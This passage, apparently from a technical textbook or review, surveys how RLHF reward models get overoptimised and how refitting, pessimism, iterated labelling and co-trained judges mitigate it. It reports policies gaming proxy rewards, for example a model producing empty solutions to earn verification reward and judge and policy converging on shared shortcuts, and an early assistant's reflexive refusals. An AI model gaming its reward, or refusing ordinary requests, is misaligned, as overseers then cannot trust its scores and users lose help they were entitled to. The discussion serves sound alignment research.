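In the model, labels give no information about answers outside the compared pairs, but real reward models are useful because they generalise. The experiment's test answers were new and nobody had compared them, so under the theorem's assumptions the gain would have been zero. Even on the training answers, the gain could not have exceeded 0.56σ, because each answer appeared in only one pair. The growth in the experiment must have come entirely from patterns that the proxies learned from some answers and applied to others.

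Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises across questions. The model is more plausible if each entry on its list stands for a kind of answer rather than a single text. But the proof doesn't show that generalisation works this way, so the good fit supports the formula more than the mechanism. The experimenters also increased M by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two questions and the largest a thousand, so the extra gain may come as much from the variety of questions as from the number of labels.

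The model also excludes choosing comparisons based on the results of earlier ones. With 3,000 exact comparisons, a knockout tournament can find the best of 3,001 answers, while comparing every pair covers only 77. If the team could also wait for the question before choosing its pairs, every compared answer could be admissible and p would be 1. Using 3,000 comparisons on one question would then have the same ceiling, 4.17σ, as using 300,000 chosen in advance with p at 0.01. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

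They also leave policy training to future work. Both of their selection methods choose among answers the reference policy has already written. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that reinforcement learning gained much less reward than best-of-n for the same divergence, so a trained policy might fall well below these curves.

A more worrying assumption is that an answer nobody compared is as good, on average, as the reference policy's usual choice. Under this assumption, the worst that ignorance can do is prevent any improvement over the reference policy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a similar model without this protection, in which most possible outcomes are far worse than leaving things alone. An untrained robot will probably just fall over, but a highly capable one that maximises an arbitrary score for camera images might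 rearrange the world to raise that score. They prove that, under their conditions, pursuing a fixed objective with enough skill leads to catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. A set of 300,000 yes-or-no labels contains at most 300,000 bits. Like Aouad and colleagues, they conclude that optimisation should be limited, and they show that the right limit makes the results valuable as well as safe.

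The assumption of normally distributed rewards seems less important. In four test questions that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values, but the formula still fitted the overall results. The proof of the ceiling requires only that the rewards' upper tail be no heavier than a normal distribution's.

The experiment used no human labels, so it doesn't show whether the formula holds for human judgement. *WorldPM* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It trained preference models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons drawn from public forums. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers, but their agreement with people's subjective preferences showed no such trend. These tests measured how well the models predicted preferences, not how much a policy gained from optimising against the models.

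## Reweighting old labels to fit the current policy

A team that can't afford new labels may still get more out of its old ones by refitting the reward model, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the policy's current behaviour. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) develops this idea for language models. The theory is clear, but the experiments do not establish how much the reweighting itself contributes.

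### When unlimited labels leave a bias

*Covariate shift* occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Here the inputs are pairs of answers. Training changes which pairs the policy produces, but the judge would still label any given pair the same way.

Suppose the original policy answers a question with plain text 50% of the time, a short list 45% and a long list 5%. The judge prefers a short list to plain text in 80% of comparisons, but a long list to plain text in only 20%. A reward model that can detect a list but not its length has only one number to learn, the bonus for a list. When the original policy produces a list and a plain answer together, the list is short in 90% of cases, so the list wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of these comparisons. The best bonus is then log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. Pairs of lists don't affect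 the bonus, because this reward model scores both lists alike.

If training reversed the two shares, to 5% short lists and 45% long ones, lists would win only 26% of comparisons with plain text, and the best bonus would be −1.05. The stored labels would still give +1.05, however many more were collected on the original policy's answers.

Ackermann and colleagues make the same argument in general form. The reward model that best fits the first policy's answers is generally not the best one for a later policy, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and practice.

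This lasting bias arises only if the reward model is too simple to express the judge's true scores, a problem statisticians call *misspecification*. Given enough pairs from either policy, a model with separate bonuses for short and long lists would learn +1.39 and −1.39. With few labels, it might estimate the long-list bonus badly, because only a tenth of the relevant stored pairs contain a long list, but more labels would fix this.

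Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that reweighting is unnecessary when some setting of the model matches the truth. For a broad class of such models, no method beats ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Reweighting can help when no setting matches the truth and the weights are bounded. They argue that today's large models are flexible enough to come close to matching it. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no setting of a reward model matches the truth, but don't test the assumption.

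### Deriving the weight

Let π₀ be the policy that wrote the stored answers and π the current one. For a given question, the original policy produces the answers y and y′ with probability π₀(y)π₀(y′), and the current policy produces them with probability π(y)π(y′). If ℓ(y, y′) is the reward model's average loss on that pair, its loss under the current policy is

Σ π(y)π(y′) ℓ(y, y′) = Σ π₀(y)π₀(y′) w(y, y′) ℓ(y, y′), where w(y, y′) = [π(y)/π₀(y)] × [π(y′)/π₀(y′)].

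The right-hand side averages over pairs from the original policy, which are the pairs in the store. The team can therefore estimate the loss under the current policy by multiplying each stored comparison's loss by w, a method called *importance weighting*. The judge's preferences don't appear in w because they are the same under both policies, so the weighting doesn't correct any errors in the old verdicts.

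A language model can compute the probability of any text, so reweighting requires no new answers or verdicts. It does require the original policy's probabilities for the old answers, which a team may not have if it bought or downloaded its comparisons.

In the example, a comparison of plain text with a short list gets a weight of (0.5/0.5) × (0.05/0.45) = 1/9, and a comparison of plain text with a long list gets a weight of 9. Out of 1,000 stored comparisons between a list and plain text, the 900 with short lists now count as 100, and the 100 with long lists count as 900. Short lists won 720 comparisons and long lists won 20, which now count as 80 + 180 = 260 wins. The refitted bonus is −1.05, as it would be with fresh labels.

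### Large weights and missing answers

The refit now depends mostly on 100 comparisons. The effective sample size, usually measured as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 123 instead of 1,000. Language models can produce far larger weights. If the current policy makes every token in two 50-token answers 10% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.1^100, or about 14,000.

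Ackermann and colleagues bound the resulting error. Suppose there are N stored comparisons, no weight exceeds W and no loss exceeds C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the refitted model's loss under the current policy exceeds the lowest loss possible for a model of its kind by at most

4W·G + W·C·√(2 ln(2/δ)/N),

where G measures how easily such models can fit random noise, and shrinks as N grows. Both terms are proportional to the largest weight. The second shrinks only with the square root of N, so offsetting a tenfold rise in W takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

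Weighting cannot recover an answer that is missing from the store. Language models give every possible text some probability, so the formula never divides by zero, but a finite store can still lack rare answers. Suppose the original policy writes a long list once in a million answers. A store of 278,496 pairs, the number in these experiments, then has a 57% chance of containing no long list. In that case, every stored comparison between a list and plain text would involve a short list and have the same weight, so the refit would return the old bonus.

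Practitioners often accept some bias to keep the weights small. One method raises each weight w to a power η between 0 and 1, where η = 1 gives the full correction and η = 0 gives none. Another replaces w with w/(α + (1 − α)w), which can't exceed 1/(1 − α).

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar tension in theory when the weights anticipate the trained policy. The best policy under a KL penalty favours answers in proportion to e^(R/β), so a team can use that factor as a weight before it trains the policy. The paper studies this in a simplified setting where the reward depends on one hidden feature of the input. A small β can bring a higher reward but amplifies learning errors. Strong weighting early on also concentrates the fit on a few misleading high-scoring examples before the network has learned the feature.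 The paper therefore analyses a two-stage scheme, with mild weights while the network learns the feature and stronger ones afterwards. If an imperfect reward model supplies the weights, its errors narrow the range of β that works.

### Retraining in stages

Refitting the reward model after every policy update would cost too much, so Ackermann and colleagues do it in stages:

1. Fit the reward model to the stored comparisons and train the policy on 100,000 sampled answers.
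2. Compute the weights for the current policy and refit the reward model to the same comparisons.
3. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, since the refitted reward model should be most accurate there.
4. Reset the *value function*, a network that predicts the reward and serves as a baseline during training, along with the optimiser's running averages. Then train on another 100,000 answers and return to step 2.

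The first test of this method was a toy problem in which the policy picks points on a plane. The reward model had only four hidden units, too few to represent the true reward. The weights on the old labels were neither flattened nor capped. Standard training improved at first and then got worse, while three rounds of the staged method came close to the best possible result.

The language-model experiments used the gold-model method, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The policies summarised Reddit posts or answered short chatbot requests. The table gives the percentage of outputs that the gold model scored higher than the dataset's reference answers.

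| Task and policy | Before training | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
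| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. For the summaries, standard training and the three-stage method both used 300,000 sampled answers, so extra samples don't explain the difference. The three-stage method took 653 minutes, and standard training took 549. The three-stage method also had a higher win rate, 70.4% against 57.0%, when GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the labels and the final judgements.

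### How much of the gain comes from the weights

All the runs in the table flattened the weights by raising the ratio to the power η = 0.001. This alone would give a pair that has become e^50 times more likely a weight of e^0.05, or about 1.05. The runs also used α = 0.9, which limits the ratio to 10 before flattening, so no weight could exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. Weights can move somewhat further below 1 for pairs that the policy has stopped producing. A log-ratio of −50 gives a weight of 0.95, and −200 gives 0.82.

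In the list example, these settings would move the bonus from 1.046 to 1.045, but the correct value is −1.046. An appendix to the paper describes η = 0.001 as roughly taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios in answers of 106 tokens. For a pair of such answers, the geometric mean would require a power of 1/212, or 0.0047, which is almost five times as large as 0.001.

Stronger weights did no better than weaker ones. In two-stage runs without the cap, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for standard training. These results show no sign that the gain depends on the size of the correction, although larger weights may have removed more bias but added enough noise to offset the benefit.

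A further test, with one run per version on the summarisation task, separates some of the method's other parts.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Standard training, value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| Standard training, KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. Ackermann and colleagues note that ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs, resets its reference in the same way. Because moving the reference loosens the KL penalty, they also tried standard training with smaller penalties, which helped but didn't match the full method. The best penalty they found for standard training was lower than the one in their main comparison, so that baseline was a little weaker than it could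 have been.

That leaves at most about 4 points for the refit and the weights together, unless they work only in combination with the moved reference. The two-stage method leads the moved-reference version by 1.1 points, which is less than the standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 across repeated runs in the main experiment. The paper doesn't state how long the moved-reference version trained, so it's unclear whether the fair comparison is with two stages or three.

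The experiments lack the decisive test, a version that refits the reward model without weights. Refitting alone might help, because a second reward model could give lower scores to answers that the policy adopted by exploiting the first. Coste and colleagues' ensembles helped for the same reason. The experiments support the staged procedure as a whole, but they don't establish that importance weighting makes it work.

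Refitting more often, as the theory recommends, made the results worse. Refitting every 10,000 answers gave a much lower final gold score than refitting every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value function, which was reset at each refit, never had time to become accurate.

Three of the same researchers tested the method again in Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm and Pythia 1B, standard training ended at a win rate of 21.0%, and a single run with the correction ended at 57.6%. However, the standard runs had peaked at 55.8% before declining, so the correction mainly prevented a collapse. The paper describes the correction as retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers, whereas the original method reweights the stored ones, so it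 isn't certain what this run tested.

### Weighting DPO and labelling by machine

*Weighted preference optimisation* (WPO), which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, multiplies each comparison's DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities for the two answers, without dividing by the original policy's. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is a correct importance weight only if the original policy gave every answer the same probability. Suppose both policies give one answer 50% of the time and another 5%. Neither probability has changed, so the correct weight for each answer is 1. WPO gives the first answer ten times the weight of the second, although it already appears ten times as often in the stored data. In Ackermann and colleagues' six tests, WPO raised DPO's win rate in three and lowered it in three. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance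 Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also applies importance sampling to DPO and its relatives.

A team could instead label the current policy's answers by machine. The simplest way is to have the old reward model label them and then retrain it on its own labels, but this adds no new information about the judge. Suppose the model scores answer A 0.4 above answer B, which corresponds to a 60% chance that the judge prefers A. If the team records A as the winner, the loss falls whenever the gap widens, so retraining makes the model more confident whether or not it was right. If the team records a 60% preference for A, the loss is already at its minimum, so retraining changes nothing.

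Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. At each step they treated the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a group as winner and loser, and updated the reward model's final layer. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 25.6% to 27.8% for one policy and from 32.6% to 33.9% for another, but the win rate on summaries fell from 75.2% to 67.0%.

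Their own method also feeds the policy's internal activations to the reward model, and reached 81.0% on summaries. When they replaced the activations with random noise in a dialogue test, the result was worse than with no updating. The activations evidently carry useful information about answer quality, but the method still can't detect when a judge objects to a new kind of answer.

Reward learning on policy (RLP), from Lang and colleagues in 2024, can base its labels on agreement among the policy's answers. It samples ten answers to a question and groups those that imply one another. If the largest group is big enough, RLP labels an answer from that group the winner and an answer from another group the loser. A mistake that the policy makes consistently will therefore be labelled the winner. Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own implementation, and it did worse than standard training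 in three of four tests.

An old reward model's labels are more useful for training the policy than for retraining the reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO and then ran two more rounds, in which a fixed reward model labelled the policy's new answers. The win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.6% in the first round, but only to 13.9% in the second. When the DPO-trained policy scored the answers itself, the win rate reached 11.0% in the first round and 11.1% in the second. The policy's scores were also less accurate than a separate reward model's on data from unfamiliar sources.

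### Pessimism where labels are sparse

Importance weighting is meant to extract as much information as possible from a few relevant labels, whereas a pessimistic method treats those labels as unreliable. In the list example, a pessimistic method would avoid long lists because the store contains little information about them.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, describe two ways that sparse labels can mislead training. A poor answer with few comparisons may win them by luck, so training promotes it. A good answer with few comparisons may lose them, so training suppresses it even if the starting policy already favoured it. Such results are common under the Bradley–Terry model, where the worse of two answers still wins 27% of single comparisons if their true scores differ by 1.

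They prove that the first problem can badly affect DPO and several related methods even when the best answer has plenty of labels. In some cases with just three possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1, the trained policy has at least a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available policy. For DPO, this holds however strong the KL penalty is, because the penalty doesn't protect against an answer that is common under the reference policy but rare in the store. Such answers can easily occur if other models wrote the stored answers.

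The POWER-DL method trains the policy against pessimistic reward estimates and gradually adjusts untrustworthy labels until they stop influencing training. It beat DPO by up to 13.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0. Its pessimistic part guarantees a policy competitive with the best one the data cover well, so training may miss a better policy that relies on unlabelled answers.

Ono and colleagues apply pessimism during policy training instead. Their algorithm compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. It makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so the direction of each update depends on which side of the average the answer falls. They calculate Δ, the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move the answer to the other side, and multiply its update by

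1 − ε/Δ,

where ε sets the degree of caution. If ε is 1, an answer with Δ = 4 keeps 75% of its update and one with Δ = 1.25 keeps 20%. With Δ = 0.5 the factor is −1, which reverses the update.

On summaries with Pythia 1B, this reached 60.0%, compared with 57.6% for the single run with off-policy correction. One run that combined the two reached 62.3%. An ensemble of three reward models, with a penalty for disagreement, reached only 6.1%, much worse than Coste and colleagues reported for similar ensembles. On chatbot requests with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, standard training reduced the win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while the cautious updates raised it to 48.6%.

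This is probably because the reward model stayed more accurate. In the summarisation runs, its agreement with the gold model on pairs of the policy's current answers fell towards 50%, or chance, under standard training, but stayed around 60% with cautious updates. The new method doesn't replace the KL penalty, since both methods collapsed when the penalty was very weak. The experimenters also used the gold model's win rates to choose each method's settings, which a team with only stored labels could not do. The method downweights only scores that a small change would reverse, so it gives little protection against a reward model that is confidently wrong.

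## Collecting fresh labels in rounds: Anthropic's assistant and the AlpacaFarm experiments

Reweighting can't supply comparisons that the store lacks, so a team eventually has to get new ones from the judge. The 2017 Atari experiments did this continuously while the policy trained. With large language models, it is often easier to work in rounds. In each round, the team collects comparisons of the latest policy's answers, fits a new reward model and trains a new policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this for an early assistant with 52 billion parameters.

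### High scores, few examples

Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's assistant and picked the better of two replies at each turn. A reward model trained on the helpfulness comparisons was well calibrated on comparisons it had not seen. When it predicted that 73% of people would prefer a reply, about 73% did.

Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate at comparing good replies. When they kept only the pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: good replies are harder to tell apart, the data contained few of them, and two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores. Collecting new comparisons can add more examples of good replies, but it doesn't make them easier to tell apart.

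Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards these high scores. To see the effect, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained the policy on one model's scores and used the other only as a check. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust to this training.

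Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers and policies, so the two models, like the ensembles described earlier, could share mistakes that the test can't detect.

In the most visible failure, early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. These replies earned harmlessness scores near the top of the range in the stored data. When collecting data on harmful requests, crowdworkers had tried to provoke bad replies and picked the more harmful of each pair, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few thoughtful refusals. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

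### New comparisons every week

For helpfulness, Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers compare replies from their best policies, then trained new reward models and policies on the new and old comparisons together. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. The helpfulness data eventually had three parts: 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, 52,000 from a model that usually showed the best of 16 replies, and 22,000 from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

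The newer replies were better and harder to judge. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for the initial model's replies, 70% for the best-of-16 replies and 67% for the later policies' replies.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained with the weekly data to an earlier one. But the newer assistant had also trained on about 20% more comparisons and with better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy on the 44,000 initial comparisons and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each part. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy.

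This is good evidence for refreshing the data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because another third of the mixture came from best-of-16 replies. The pool of crowdworkers also changed, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, so the newer labels may have been better for reasons unrelated to the policy. Each version had only one run, and its training requests came partly from its own comparisons, so the requests differed between versions.

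Even with fresh labels, the final reward model predicted much larger improvements during training than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy in training wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas the competing policies in the crowdworkers' tests wrote every reply. Adding up score differences can also mislead. If people prefer A to B 88% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they prefer A to C 98% of the time, but the real figure may be lower.

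### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Anthropic would have needed a great many human labels to trace the drift through every round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, traced such drift with the gold-model method, using instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating human feedback. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their gold model had 7 billion, and their proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some tests.

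In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The experimenters fitted a new proxy and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps, with a KL penalty coefficient of only 0.0001. Every 300 steps they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one setting with four.

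In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the reference policy kept a positive gold score even at that distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third.

### Which labels and reward models to keep

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels: keeping all of them, keeping only the newest 1,000, and drawing a sample of constant size from all rounds. Keeping all of them gave the highest gold scores, with the clearest lead between 50 and 200 nats.

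Most of that lead probably comes from the amount of data. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the labels had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000 each. The mixed sample was the same size as the newest batch and did only slightly better. Sampling so that each instruction appeared exactly once made little further difference. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so old labels may have been unusually valuable here. A team that collects 100,000 new comparisons in each round might benefit less from keeping them.

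Old labels also stay relevant if the policy restarts from the reference policy in each round, because it then produces the kinds of answers those labels cover again before it reaches new ones. However, keeping the old labels makes the reward model take longer to train with every round.

Keeping the old reward models might take less compute than retraining on all the labels. Wolf and colleagues tried combining models by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters to make a single network. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging gave no clear advantage over using the newest model alone.

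One possible reason is that the old models bring back mistakes the latest one has corrected. Suppose the judge would give an answer 0.1, the first-round model gives it 0.9, and the latest model has learned to give it 0.1. Averaging the two models' scores gives 0.5, which restores half the error. Taking the lowest score avoids this but keeps any old score that was too low. Combining scores helped more with larger reward models. By the fourth round, with 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the results of keeping all the labels.

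### Where to restart the policy

The new policy can start from the reference policy, from the last round's policy, or from a point between the last round's starting and final parameters. Bai and colleagues restarted from the reference policy in every round, and Wolf and colleagues found this to be the most robust choice.

Continuing from the last policy gave the worst results. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimisation had made their answers less varied, so reinforcement learning had few alternatives to reinforce. Starting from an intermediate point brought steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

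Restarting discards everything the policy has learned, both harmful and useful. In each round, the policy has to relearn the useful behaviour within the same number of training steps, which limits how much it can improve. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the intermediate starting point might catch up after more rounds, particularly since it improved a lot with the larger reward models.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ackermann and colleagues, whose staged method did well even though each stage continued from the current policy. The results may differ because of when each stage ended. Wolf and colleagues trained far past the peak of the gold score in the first round, so the next round started from a damaged policy. They recommend stopping early if a team doesn't intend to restart.

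### Why some overoptimisation remained

Labels are fresh only at the start of a round. The reward model then stays fixed for 6,000 steps while the policy moves away from the answers the judge compared. Wolf and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale and measured the mismatch between their distributions. The mismatch shrank as the policy approached the kinds of answers in the labelled data, and grew again as it moved beyond them. This happened in every round, most rapidly in the first.

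Correcting the reward model also changes which of its remaining errors the next policy will exploit. Suppose the judge likes all answers equally, but the reward model overrates answers that quote a statistic by 0.4 and answers that end with a summary by 0.3. Each kind makes up 1% of the reference policy's answers. A new round of labels corrects the score for statistics but misses the smaller error, and the policy restarts from the reference policy. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the best policy under each reward model gives these shares:

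| Policy | With a statistic | With a summary | Other | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.007 |
| Trained before the correction | 85.6% | 11.6% | 2.8% | 0.38 |
| Trained after the correction | 0.2% | 80.3% | 19.5% | 0.24 |

The correction reduces the average error by more than a third, but it also makes summaries the dominant habit. The next round will contain plenty of them, so the team can correct that error too. But only about four of the 2,000 newest answers will include a statistic. If the team fits the reward model to those labels alone, the model could start overrating statistics again, and the policy would return to its first habit. Keeping the old labels guards against this.

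Wolf and colleagues relate the loop to *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is *performatively stable* if optimising a policy against it, labelling that policy's answers and refitting produces the same reward model. Repeated refitting converges quickly to such a model if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly.

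Reinforcement learning generally breaks the second condition. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally common in the reference policy, and the penalty coefficient is again 0.05. If the reward model's preference shifts from 0.1 in favour of one kind to 0.1 in favour of the other, the first kind's share drops from 88% to 12%. The rounds may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Answers too alike to compare

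Fresh labels are less informative if the policy's answers have become less varied. Suppose a team pays for 1,000 judgements on random pairs of answers to learn whether people prefer answers with a worked example. If half the policy's answers contain one, about 500 of the pairs will compare an answer that has an example with one that doesn't. If 95% contain one, only about 95 pairs will, and at 99% only about 20.

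Bai and colleagues worried about this because reinforcement learning tends to narrow a policy's range of answers. They partly addressed it by showing crowdworkers replies from several policies at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds. Asghari and colleagues made the policy's word choice more varied when generating answers for comparison, then searched each batch for an informative pair. For example, when the task was to classify a comment's sentiment, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" showed which reading the judge thought correct, while a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would have taught the reward model almost nothing.

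Two answers can also differ in content but be almost equally good. It takes about 15 comparisons to distinguish a judge's preference from a coin toss if the judge prefers one kind of answer 75% of the time, but about 380 if the rate is 55%. As a policy improves, more of its pairs of answers are likely to be nearly equal in quality, which may help explain why later rounds bring smaller gains.

### Training the judge alongside the policy

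The reward model still falls behind the policy between rounds of human labelling, so many projects in 2025 and 2026 update the two together, with new labels from a model or a program. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems with known answers. At each step, a rule-based checker finds a correct solution among the policy's new ones, and a language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the correct version higher.

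A 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 38.5% accuracy on five benchmarks before training. Training against a fixed reward model lowered its average to 24.8%, while training against the updated one raised it to 42.7%. In a run with a different small model, the fixed reward model's scores jumped to nearly the maximum around step 120, just as accuracy collapsed.

An ordinary accuracy test would have been almost no help in detecting the problem. The fixed reward model correctly classified 89.4% of a standard set of stored solutions, and the updated one stayed at around 89.7% throughout training. The errors that ruined the policy were evidently rare in the test set.

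The updates worked because the checker almost never accepts a wrong solution, although it rejects more than a third of correct ones. Using the checker alone as the reward raised accuracy to 42.2%, so joint training added only half a point. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with clear criteria for correctness.

Other experiments with frozen judges found the same pattern. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen model that checked solutions made more errors as the policy improved, and updating it along with the policy reduced those errors. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside a model that sets tasks and a model that solves them. A version with a frozen judge performed as well at first, but fell behind once the judge could no longer distinguish the solver's good answers from its bad ones. *VeriFine* (2026), which trains models to reason about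 physical situations, refined its judge between rounds. Gains shrank here too, with the policy's reasoning score rising from 67.7 to 70.6 and then to 71.6.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) separates the effect of new answers from that of a new judge. Its judge writes yes-or-no criteria for each group of answers, and a second, frozen model applies them. After one round of policy training, the experimenters continued training the judge on either the original policy's answers or the current policy's. The current policy's answers improved the judge more, and the original policy's sometimes made it worse. The experimenters then trained the policy further with either the previous judge or the updated one, and the updated judge produced larger gains on all four writing and chat benchmarks.

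Nobody labelled the new answers in this method. The judge gets a reward for criteria that some of the current answers meet and others don't. This reward alone can't show which answers are better, because swapping every "yes" and "no" would leave it unchanged. A stored set of ranked answers provides that information, because the judge's criteria must also put those answers in the right order. Across six tests of the judge, average accuracy was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the stored rankings and 52.7% without the reward for telling current answers apart. Old judgements can therefore help train a judge for new answers, as long as the old rankings reflect what people want.

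### When policy and judge adapt to each other

Training both models together can let them settle on an easy way to earn reward. *V₁* (2026) describes a loop that can arise when one model learns both to solve problems and to verify solutions. If the verification training includes pairs in which both solutions are wrong, the model may start producing empty solutions. These are trivial to recognise as wrong, so the model earns a high reward for verification while its solutions get worse.

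The policy and the judge can also come to share a mistake. If a judge learns from its own verdicts that confident answers are good, and the policy learns to sound confident, their agreement will rise without any improvement in the answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that such loops can leave both models relying on the same shortcuts unless an outside source, such as human preference data, corrects them. It also describes adversarial methods, which train the reward model specifically against the policy's latest exploits. These methods can fix known weaknesses without new human labels each time, but they still need some way to recognise an exploit.

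*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a language model for that job. The model reads the policy's highly rewarded answers, looks for signs of exploitation and writes descriptions of behaviour to penalise. A judge checks later answers against these descriptions, and the system drops penalties that the policy no longer triggers. This keeps the list short, but a behaviour may have disappeared only because it was penalised. In the earlier example, dropping the correction for statistics would let the statistics return, and the language model would have to detect them again.

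### What to do with labels from earlier checkpoints

Production teams rarely run the RLHF pipeline just once, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and they keep updating their preference data, test questions, safety policies and reward models. WeChat Search uses a model trained with DynamicRubric to answer tens of millions of requests a day, and it refreshes the stored rankings to keep its judge in line with changing goals. In a live test, the model significantly increased search volume and the time people spent on the service, though neither directly measures answer quality.

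Researchers in these experiments usually add new comparisons to the old ones. Bai and colleagues did this each week, and Asghari and colleagues' periodic method refits its reward model to every batch collected so far. The earlier Atari experiments discarded their oldest labels, but those labels described almost random play.

Relabelling old examples, by contrast, isn't always worthwhile. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour, using labels derived from the model before training. Since training changes that behaviour, the experimenters tried regenerating labels from the current model every 30, 62 or 125 steps. They saw no benefit in their reinforcement learning results and advise against the extra computation in that setting. Before relabelling everything, a team can relabel a small random sample to see how many labels have changed.

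## Language models as judges: scoring against a written rubric

A language model can judge each answer as soon as the policy writes it, so no label has to wait for the next round. Developers now train this way on many open-ended tasks, such as giving medical advice. They write a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each, and reward the policy with the weighted share of criteria that its answer meets:

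R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not.

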